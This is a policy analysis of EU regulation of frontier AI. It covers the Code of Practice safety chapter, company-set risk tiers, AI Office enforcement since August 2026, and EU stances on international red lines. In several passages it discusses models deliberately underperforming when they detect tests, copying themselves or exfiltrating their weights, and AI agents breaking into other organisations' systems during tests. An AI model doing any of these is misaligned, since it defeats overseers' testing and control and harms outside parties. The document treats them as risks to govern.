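The simplification law did not change the duties for models with systemic risk, but Article 55 of the AI Act sets out those duties in only a few lines. Almost all the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which outside experts wrote for the Commission between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The EU could therefore have weakened the rules without changing the law, and the experts were writing just as the Commission was shifting its message toward growth.

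Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the finished chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

### What a provider has to do

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.) Suppose a company that has signed the Code is developing a model that might be able to copy itself to other computers. Before it releases the model in the EU, it has to do the following:

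1. Write a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and self-replication is one of the listed causes.
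3. Work out how each risk could lead to harm, and test the model. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, and guard against a model that performs badly on purpose because it has detected the test.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the results with "risk tiers" that the company has defined in its framework.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for flawed tests and for safeguards that fail.
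6. If the risk isn't acceptable, hold the model back or restrict its release, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.
7. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

After release, the company keeps monitoring the model. If the model's weights leak, whether through theft or because the model copied them itself, the company must report this within five days of learning that its model was involved.

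These steps also apply in part to models that are not yet on sale. Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, as well as its sale, only if the risks are acceptable. This matters a great deal for self-copying, because a model that can copy itself could escape from the laboratory, and the AI Act largely excludes research before a model reaches the market. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman relied on the Code when he told reporters that Anthropic had to assess risks even from services it might not offer in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But the full assessment is compulsory only before release. During development, a signatory may use lighter tests at points it chooses.

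### How close is this to a red line?

Risk tiers have some features of a red line. They must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond anything the model has reached. A company has to state in advance which dangerous capability it would treat as the next tier, and estimate when its models will reach it.

For self-copying, a company might place a model in the first tier if it can copy itself when someone supplies the passwords, in the second if it can break into a poorly protected computer, and in the third if it can get its own weights past the company's security. The company would then describe the safeguards it needs at each tier. It may still sell a model that reaches the third tier if it has those safeguards and judges the remaining risk acceptable. An international red line would forbid that model whatever the safeguards.

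The other big difference is that the company sets the limit. It proposes the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Its framework must describe whether governments have any influence on the decision to proceed, so a company can comply by writing that they have none. It can also change a tier afterward if it records and explains the change. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release. It may not see the full report until 15 business days after the release, if it has received an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith.

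There is a fair argument for letting companies propose the risk tiers. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that in aviation or energy, people broadly agree on what level of risk is intolerable and can measure it. Research on frontier AI hasn't reached that stage, and a threshold that officials fixed in 2025 might have been badly wrong by 2026. This justifies letting companies make the first proposal, but not letting each one keep its own threshold. A developer with strict tiers would have to hold back a model that a laxer competitor could sell, and every developer has a reason to start the forbidden tier just above the risk level of its next product.

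The AI Office can to some extent correct risk tiers that are too lax. A company with such tiers may be failing in its duty under Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks, even if it has followed its own framework exactly. So the Code could work almost like a red line if the AI Office were willing to tell a company that its threshold was too high.

The Code also requires signatories to let qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model released before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's process, unless there is reason to think its risks unacceptable. But a new model doesn't qualify if it scores noticeably higher than the reference on capability tests,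 so the second exception wouldn't cover a real advance at the frontier.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were pressing for industry-led safety standards. In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Borak (2026) reports their argument that fast-changing industry practice, alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom". A shared standard would help keep companies with laxer safety practices from gaining an advantage, but it would also let the companies that want to sell the models choose the threshold.

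### What changed between the drafts

The AI Office published the first draft in November 2024 and the final text on 10 July 2025, with two drafts in between. The table compares the first draft with the final text. The entries for the first draft come from the CSIS commentary, except for the list of risks, which comes from a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

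| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | Four |
| Highest risk tier | At least one tier that is "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", with the definition still open | Each company defines its own tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached |
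| Holding a model back | A possible response under specific conditions | A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Publication | Companies encouraged to publish their frameworks and reports | Summaries only, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk |

Dropping automated AI research from the list made less difference than the table suggests. The danger is that a model could speed up the development of its successors until people can't keep up. The final text covers this under loss of control, which includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models".

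The change on discrimination caused a political dispute. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eight negotiators of the AI Act, from the Spanish government and four political groups in the Parliament, objected in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and told Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, that she should reject a Code that didn't protect fundamental rights and democracy. One of the eight, Axel Voss, belongs to the same centre-right political family as Virkkunen and von der Leyen.

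The two sides read the AI Act's definition of systemic risk differently. It covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and lists fundamental rights among the things such risks may harm. The negotiators stressed that list, while the chairs of the drafting groups stressed the capabilities and read the definition as excluding any harm that weaker models cause just as easily. On the chairs' reading, the Code would cover a frontier model that could manipulate a whole electorate but not biased hiring software.

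The final text is a compromise that gave the negotiators part of what they wanted. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes when they draw up their list, but they can drop any that they conclude aren't systemic. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI lost little from the narrower list, and it may have helped them by keeping the AI Office's attention on a few severe dangers.

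The change to publication was a real loss. Under the final text, a company may also remove sensitive commercial information from its summaries. If companies published their tiers in full, outsiders could see which developer had the laxest threshold, which would be an easy remedy for letting companies set their own thresholds. The AI Office receives the full documents and can make this comparison, but researchers and other governments often can't.

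It is hard to tell who asked for each change. The chairs said in the third draft that they were drawing on a survey, workshops with providers and meetings of the working groups. Only 4% of the roughly 1,000 people and organisations at the opening session were model providers, but providers also had their own workshop group with the AI Office. The CSIS commentary predicted in 2024 that the most important exchanges would happen there, and that companies would object to publication because of trade secrets. The final text is consistent with that prediction but does not prove it.

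The chairs' stated aims also changed with the political mood in Brussels. They wrote of "refining our approach to proportionality" in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and of "simplifying the Code" in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which came a month after the Paris summit. If the competitiveness turn did influence them, it mostly affected the rules on disclosure and the range of risks covered. The third draft kept the rule that a company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and worded it more firmly than the first draft had.

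### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined the call for a two-year delay to these duties. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains everything that concerns dangerous models, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign.

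According to the wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Chinese developers haven't signed either, and the Commission has hinted at tougher scrutiny for companies that don't sign. Non-signatories still have to obey Article 55 if they sell models in the EU. But they haven't promised to define tiers or to stop development when a risk is unacceptable, so the AI Office would have to argue that the Act's few lines require these things.

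### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to investigate models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover took effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, as enforcement began, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission's president had not mentioned that risk in either of her main speeches on AI in 2025.

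The Commission used the new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late if the spokesman had already announced them.

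Mondaq divides the requests into two sets, and most appear to have had little to do with dangerous models. More than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they comply with copyright law. The other set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. She said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

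The companies probably had to answer the letters, although Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may decline a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. Article 91 of the Act, which covers general-purpose models, does not distinguish simple requests from others, and the Commission can fine a model provider that ignores a request.

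If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. No such evaluation, corrective order or fine against a model provider had become public by early December 2026. Three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so we can't yet conclude much from the lack of a penalty.

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve". Soares quotes one of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The questions about safety partly met these demands, but the AI Office spread its first requests widely, and outsiders find it harder to judge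 a friendly dialogue with a leading developer than a formal request.

American pressure might make the Commission cautious, but it is evidently willing to penalise an American company when it thinks it has a strong case. It announced a fine of €890 million for Google under its competition rules for large platforms, and Donald Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. For dangerous models, such orders matter more than fines, because a fine doesn't bring back a model that has copied itself.

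The AI Office also needs to find out when a company breaks the rules. When the Code came out, its chairs asked for a channel for employees to report problems anonymously, and the AI Office opened one in August 2026. Companies that build on someone else's model can also complain about its provider. But the complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, so a researcher with no professional link to a developer can't use it to report a dangerous model.

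The chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but because the Act's computation threshold is fixed, hundreds of models could soon exceed it, and a small staff would have to divide its time among them. Since August 2026 a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has supported the office, with Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The panel adds expertise, but part-time advisers can't replace staff who test models every day.

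### The cybersecurity plan of July 2026

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 July 2026, responds to the growing ability of frontier models to attack computer systems. The plan, which has no legal force, describes existing EU laws as "a solid framework" that could withstand new threats "if implemented effectively". Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

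Its most useful measure for safety is a European centre for evaluating AI models, though the Commission doesn't expect to establish it until 2027. The Commission admitted that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and called it "a matter of urgency" to have some of this expertise within the EU. It also promised criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code requires, which would make it harder for companies to claim that nobody qualified was available.

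The rest of the plan is largely about access to frontier models. Earlier in 2026 the US had temporarily barred foreigners from using some of Anthropic's most capable models, and European customers lost access. The Commission therefore promised guidance by the end of the year on how developers should give European authorities, power companies and security firms access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance will impose no new duties on developers. The Commission also wanted very large investments so that Europe could build its own frontier models.

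This is in tension with the Code. Under the Code, a developer with a dangerous model should hold it back or restrict who can use it, and staged release is a recommended safeguard. The plan also presents such restrictions as a threat to European independence. The Commission accepts that limits on access "may be justified on safety grounds". Its main objection, which is reasonable, is that developers don't explain their criteria. Still, a government that fears being left without the best models has a reason to dislike rules that keep them off the market, including international rules. It could avoid this conflict by supporting a prohibition that applied to every country, because then nobody else would have the forbidden model either.

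### Are the existing rules enough for rogue agents?

After the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, Virkkunen maintained that the EU didn't need new rules. On 9 October she said of the safety of very capable models that "we in Europe are well equipped for that", and that the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models". The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) summarised her view as "perfectly adequate" rules, which is a stronger claim than the words it quotes from her.

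She has a good case on the law's scope. Loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess, and the Commission can take a model off the European market. In July, a spokesperson for the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the first of these incidents had been "silence". The next day, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, and that both companies had briefed them (Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters). The Commission could have backed that request with a fine, which few other governments could have done.

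Her claim about the whole life cycle is weaker. The promise to assess risks during development comes mainly from the voluntary Code, and a company that hasn't signed could argue that the Act's exclusion for research exempts it. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and both sets of break-ins happened during the companies' own tests. The Code recommends isolated test environments to stop a model from taking its own weights, but it has no equally specific measure to stop an agent under test from attacking outsiders.

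A company can break an adequate rule, and the Commission had no power to punish anyone when the break-ins occurred. Better enforcement might prevent the next one. But the chairs who wrote the safety chapter thought in 2025 that "some legal gaps remain", and the Commission says it lacks enough European evaluators. Until it has them, the AI Office will depend heavily on developers' own tests and on foreign organisations to learn whether a model can escape. If it can, EU law still permits the company to keep the model and continue working with it, provided the company can make a convincing case that its safeguards will hold.

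## What has the EU said in international talks about prohibiting dangerous AI?

The AI Act can't stop a company from building a dangerous model abroad if the company never offers it in the EU. The Commission needs other governments for that, and since 2023 it has discussed frontier AI with them at a series of summits, in the G7 and at the United Nations. None of the main texts from those talks up to July 2026 contains a request to prohibit a frontier capability. The EU signed warnings about catastrophe in 2023, but by early 2026 it was endorsing a text that doesn't use the word "risk".

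### What the EU signed before the turn

The Commission was hoping for a "global deal for AI" while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules*. The Parliament debated the idea with the Commission in July 2023, and the first international texts followed that autumn.

The EU takes part in summits of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. On 30 October 2023, the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies were to look for risks such as help with biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They were also not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" and are therefore not acceptable.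 This provision sounds like a red line, but the code is voluntary, and each company decides for itself what counts as a substantial risk.

Two days later the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, which could differ by country, but made no binding commitments. In her speech at Bletchley, von der Leyen went somewhat further and called for safety procedures accepted worldwide, a standard practice of reporting serious incidents, an international system of alerts, and independent scientists with the resources to evaluate models. This would have been a fairly serious safety regime, but it would not have prohibited any models.

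These voluntary texts helped to shape a binding law within months. Negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act a few weeks after Bletchley, and the recital that lists systemic risks draws on both documents. Its phrase about models "making copies of themselves" comes almost unchanged from the Hiroshima code. It is therefore a real loss when a voluntary text leaves the dangers out.

In Seoul in May 2024, the EU came closest to discussing a limit on capabilities. Sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", a phrase the Global Call for AI Red Lines later quoted as a precedent. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. In a separate statement, the EU and ministers from 27 countries recognised that a model able to evade human oversight, for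 instance by replicating without permission, could pose severe risks. The governments planned to have proposals for their own thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris.

In Seoul, the EU and other governments planned to set thresholds for how dangerous an AI model may be. The EU's Code of Practice now leaves that decision to each company. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contains no thresholds. All the governments that made the plan share the blame for that, including the EU, which signed the declaration anyway.

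### The one binding agreement

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only one of these agreements that binds states. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024 (EU Monitor), four days before Draghi published his report. The EU therefore signed before the turn but did most of the work of joining afterward. The Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The governments gave final approval on 21 April 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

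The convention requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. Article 16 also requires each state to assess whether it needs a "moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with those values. This is the closest that any binding text the EU has joined comes to an international prohibition on AI. It still falls well short of one, because a state can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it, and two states can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

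The Council of Europe's AI convention would do little about a model that can copy itself, because Article 16 covers bans on uses of AI, not on capabilities. The convention also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, and it lets states exclude activities that protect national security. The EU plans to fulfil its obligations through the AI Act and other existing laws, so joining required almost no changes to its own rules.

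Ratification is still evidence against a general retreat. If the EU had turned against binding international rules, it could have left the convention unratified, as every signatory had done until March 2026. By ratifying, the EU showed that it would accept an international duty that its own law already met.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly in New York, a group of scientists, politicians and campaigners urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI "by the end of 2026". They said the red lines should be operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the initiative, called the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

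More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the appeal at its launch, according to *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders in call* (Armangau, 2025). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations as supporters, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

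Several signatories came from EU politics:

- Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act with a colleague and co-chairs its working group on AI;
- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who negotiated the Act for his group;
- Maria João Rodrigues, a former Portuguese minister and former member of the European Parliament;
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland;
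- Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy.

Letta, one of the signatories, wrote a report in April 2024 on the EU's single market that politicians often cite together with Draghi's. Like Draghi, he wanted European companies to find it easier to raise money and grow, and he evidently saw no conflict between that and a global ban on the most dangerous AI. But none of the signatories shown on the campaign's website was a serving commissioner or a minister in an EU government, so none of them could commit the EU to anything.

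#### What it would forbid

The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines. It wants scientists and diplomats to work them out, and offers examples to show what they might look like. By mid-2026 there were ten. Six concern uses of AI:

- handing decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- systems that pass themselves off as human;
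- child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children;
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion.

The other four concern what a system can do. Governments would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the deployment of systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. They would forbid anyone to develop a system that can't be shut down immediately when people lose control of it. They would also forbid the "development and deployment" of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

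The EU could have supported some of these without changing its own rules. The AI Act already bans social scoring and requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines, and the simplification law has since banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The two military examples lie outside the Act and would mostly be for national governments to decide. The rule on replication would be new everywhere. It bans a capability from development onward, so a company would break it by training a self-copying model in its own laboratory.

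The wording has a gap, though. If "without explicit human authorization" describes the copying, a model that copies itself only on command would be legal until someone stole it or it stopped following instructions. Any treaty would have to settle this point, which the campaign has postponed by leaving definitions to experts.

#### How it would work

The campaign proposes a treaty with a list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. States would license advanced systems and punish violations at home, while an international body would inspect companies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material. Licensing alone would go further than EU law, which lets providers sell frontier models without permission.

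Nobody could have negotiated all this in 15 months. The EU took 20 months just to go from signing the Council of Europe convention to ratifying it. But the campaign's timetable is more modest than its headline. It suggests aiming, for the end of 2026, for either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments that starts treaty talks. Before that, states could endorse a few initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July.

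The campaign cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as part of its answer to the objection that the US and China would refuse to join. A coalition of smaller countries negotiated that treaty although the largest military powers stayed out. The precedent is encouraging for the EU but limited, because a landmine ban saves lives in every country that joins, even if others refuse. A ban on self-copying models would leave nearly all of the danger in place if it didn't cover the US and China, which have most of the leading developers. A treaty without them would be worth having mainly because they could join it later.

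#### Did the EU answer?

Neither the Commission nor the Council is known to have answered the call publicly, though a spokesman may have commented or a commissioner may have replied by letter. Neither institution endorsed the call in any of the EU's international texts over the following ten months.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't claim the Commission's support in its website's list of achievements since the launch, though it had every reason to announce it. The list does include six workshops in five countries, attended by representatives of "the EU, UK, Brazil, India" and others. That claim needs some caution, since the same list includes JD Vance among the leaders who favour binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris. If EU officials did attend, they knew about the proposal and had a chance to discuss it.

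The call asks governments to agree on red lines without specifying them, so the EU had no finished proposal to respond to. The Commission also can't promise a treaty on its own, because the Council has to authorise negotiations. But a political statement is quick to approve, so the Commission could have broken its silence by saying that it supported talks in principle, or that it opposed them and why.

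### The statement on superintelligence

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter appeal. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Robinson signed this appeal too, as did people from opposite sides of politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

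This is a plain capability ban, so it is easier to answer with a yes or no than the call for red lines. But it would be harder to write into law, because a government would have to recognise a system on the way to superintelligence before that system existed. A rule against self-copying would be easier to write into law, because a company can already test a model for that ability.

We found no reply from the Commission or the Council to this statement either, and none of the texts the EU joined in 2026 mentions superintelligence. The statement names no forum or deadline and doesn't address the EU in particular, so we can infer less from this silence than from the silence on red lines. The Commission's silence is still odd, because its AI Continent Action Plan had said in April that the next generation of models might bring a leap towards AGI, and the scientists were proposing to prohibit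 superintelligence, the step after that.

### Three meetings in 2026

The EU was represented at the India summit and the UN meeting in Geneva, where the campaign had hoped governments would begin to agree on red lines. It was also represented at a G7 summit held between the two.

#### New Delhi, February

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the text that the EU was to endorse in New Delhi. The text is mostly about spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, better skills, more open-source software and lower energy use. The words "risk" and "safety" don't appear, and "voluntary" appears ten times. In the passage on security, the participants recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks, and note that better understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

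Member governments received a revised draft on 10 February, in a working paper from the Council of the European Union. Three days later the Council's staff circulated the version for endorsement, with identical wording. Any government that wanted a sentence on severe risk therefore either didn't ask for one in those three days or didn't get it. Governments may have asked earlier, since the draft had already been revised at least once. India had chosen the themes.

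The EU was among the 91 endorsers of the New Delhi summit declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The European Commission's press release, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), mentions frontier AI only as something for Europe to build. Virkkunen launched a competition for large European models at the summit, and the Commission invited companies to join an expert forum on Europe's frontier AI projects.

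#### Evian, June

A few days before the G7 met in Evian in June, the US government made Anthropic suspend two frontier models, so leaders could no longer ignore the subject. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session. They discussed access to frontier models and cooperation against threats such as cyberterrorism, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

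The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, none of them mainly about AI. Frontier models appear in one paragraph of the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Because the models' capabilities were advancing so fast, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks". They also wanted the G7's cyber experts to share more information. Bitter quotes another commitment from the summit, to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This commitment is useful for any future limit, since states can't enforce a ban on models copying themselves unless they agree on how to test for it.

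The French president went further than the joint text. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026), he said he wanted better regulation of frontier models and international work on common standards. He warned that the models might fall "into the hands of authoritarian regimes" or of people who threaten security. This concern is about who has the models, so the natural remedy is to restrict access and share the technology among friendly democracies, which doesn't help if a model escapes from a friendly developer.

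At the summit, von der Leyen said Europe and the US should work together on AI because of their complementary strengths and common security interests, CaleaEuropeana.ro reported in *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. In 2023 she had wanted globally accepted safety procedures.

#### Geneva, July

The EU's statement at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the best evidence of the EU's own position because nobody else had to agree to the wording. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, delivered the statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), on behalf of the EU and all its member states.

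Viola said that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". He turned immediately to opportunities, such as new proteins and digital models of the human body, and to Europe's gigafactories. The dangers he listed later were harm to children, AI attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial risk, geopolitical pressure, and lost income for writers and artists. He warned against a "race to the bottom" in which people pursue technological advances at any cost. He didn't mention biological weapons, self-copying or loss of control, though the EU's Code of Practice requires frontier developers to assess the risks of biological attacks and loss of control.

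He asked other countries for evidence, broad participation and continued cooperation. He said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". He did not ask for binding rules or any prohibitions, although the red lines campaign had hoped to see a list of prohibitions at the meeting.

Viola wanted evidence first because governments were making decisions, or failing to make them, "based on projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure", and only independent, peer-reviewed research could give policy a solid basis. This is a fair criticism of much of the debate, including the claims that rules have held Europe back. But waiting for such evidence is a poor way to handle dangers that can't be undone. The Commission's refusal two months earlier to count "hypothetical risks" in its review of prohibited practices had the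 same problem.

The EU could wait for the science and still support red lines. The campaign itself wanted the UN's new scientific panel to describe which red lines would be technically clear and verifiable. The EU could have asked the panel for this without committing itself to any red line.

### Did the position weaken?

| Text | Names severe risk from frontier AI? | Asks for binding rules? | Asks for a prohibition? |
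|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Yes, including weapons and self-copying | No | Only as voluntary guidance to companies |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | No | No |
| Seoul statement and company commitments, May 2024 | Yes, including loss of control | No | Companies promise to hold back a model whose risks they can't reduce |
| Council of Europe convention, signed September 2024 | No | Yes, it is binding | States must consider banning some uses |
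| Paris declaration, February 2025 | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No |
| G7 growth statement, June 2026 | Only "potential risks", with finance as the example | No | No |
| EU statement at the UN, July 2026 | Partly: attacks on power grids, but not loss of control | No | No |

The last column shows no decline because the EU never had a position in favour of an international ban on a frontier capability. The closest it came was voluntary standards for companies, in Hiroshima and Seoul. The middle column shows, if anything, a small rise, because the EU previously had no binding agreement on AI in force or ratified and has since ratified one.

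The international texts that the EU joins have become less explicit about the danger of AI. Every text on frontier AI that it joined in 2023 and the first half of 2024 describes a danger that could kill a great many people, but no text in the table from 2025 or 2026 does so in comparable terms.

The events themselves explain part of this change. Britain called the Bletchley summit specifically to discuss frontier safety, while India's summit was about development, so comparing the two exaggerates the drop. The US government also changed in January 2025, and any text that needed its signature would probably have become weaker whatever the EU wanted. Neither explanation applies to the Geneva statement, which the EU wrote alone for a meeting on how to govern AI. Space was not the constraint either, since the statement covered journalists' pay. Yet the EU was clearly weaker on severe risk there,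 and asked less of other governments, than von der Leyen had been in her speech at Bletchley.

The EU's stance on frontier AI was also slightly stronger in Geneva than in New Delhi, where it had endorsed a text that left out frontier AI. Five months later, Viola described frontier AI as a reason for countries to prepare together.

### What the Parliament asked for

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have been more willing than the Commission to ask for international limits. In 2018 the Parliament called for negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without meaningful human control. In April 2023, twelve MEPs working on the AI Act asked von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on controlling "very powerful" AI. This was half a year before the Bletchley summit, and before von der Leyen's own warning about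 extinction. Neither request was binding, because on foreign policy the Parliament can only urge the Commission and the governments to act.

The European Parliament has also turned toward competitiveness. On 20 May 2026 it adopted a resolution on AI and trade, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), in which MEPs warned that "premature or excessive regulatory intervention" could harm innovation and competitiveness. They noted that the UN Secretary-General wants a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons but did not repeat their own demand for one.

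In the same resolution, they wanted the Commission to seek a "global minimum floor of protections" against the gravest dangers from AI. They wanted a group of like-minded countries to then move faster and adopt higher standards among themselves. This goes further than anything the Commission proposed in Geneva seven weeks later. A global floor would also address the worry that Europe is regulating alone, because it would apply to foreign competitors as well.

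The MEPs' request is weaker than it sounds. They didn't say which dangers they meant or whether the minimum standards they wanted would forbid anything. They also suggested building those standards through the OECD's principles, UNESCO's ethics framework and the Global Partnership on AI (a forum linked to the OECD), none of which can bind a state.

The Parliament was bolder in a later resolution, probably from November 2026, which called for an international agreement "modelled on nuclear non-proliferation" on technologies that affect global security and society, with the EU taking a leading role. MEPs adopted it by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is mainly about AI in European democracy, so we can't infer from the vote how many MEPs would support a particular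 treaty.

The nuclear model can also mean different things. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, the other members promise never to acquire them, and the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that they keep that promise. Similar inspections would be valuable for AI because they would let governments verify that nobody is training a forbidden model. But dividing states into two classes would be a mistake. If the US and China could keep self-copying models and everyone else gave them up, the models would remain in the countries most able to build them, and a model that escaped from an American laboratory would be just as dangerous in Europe.

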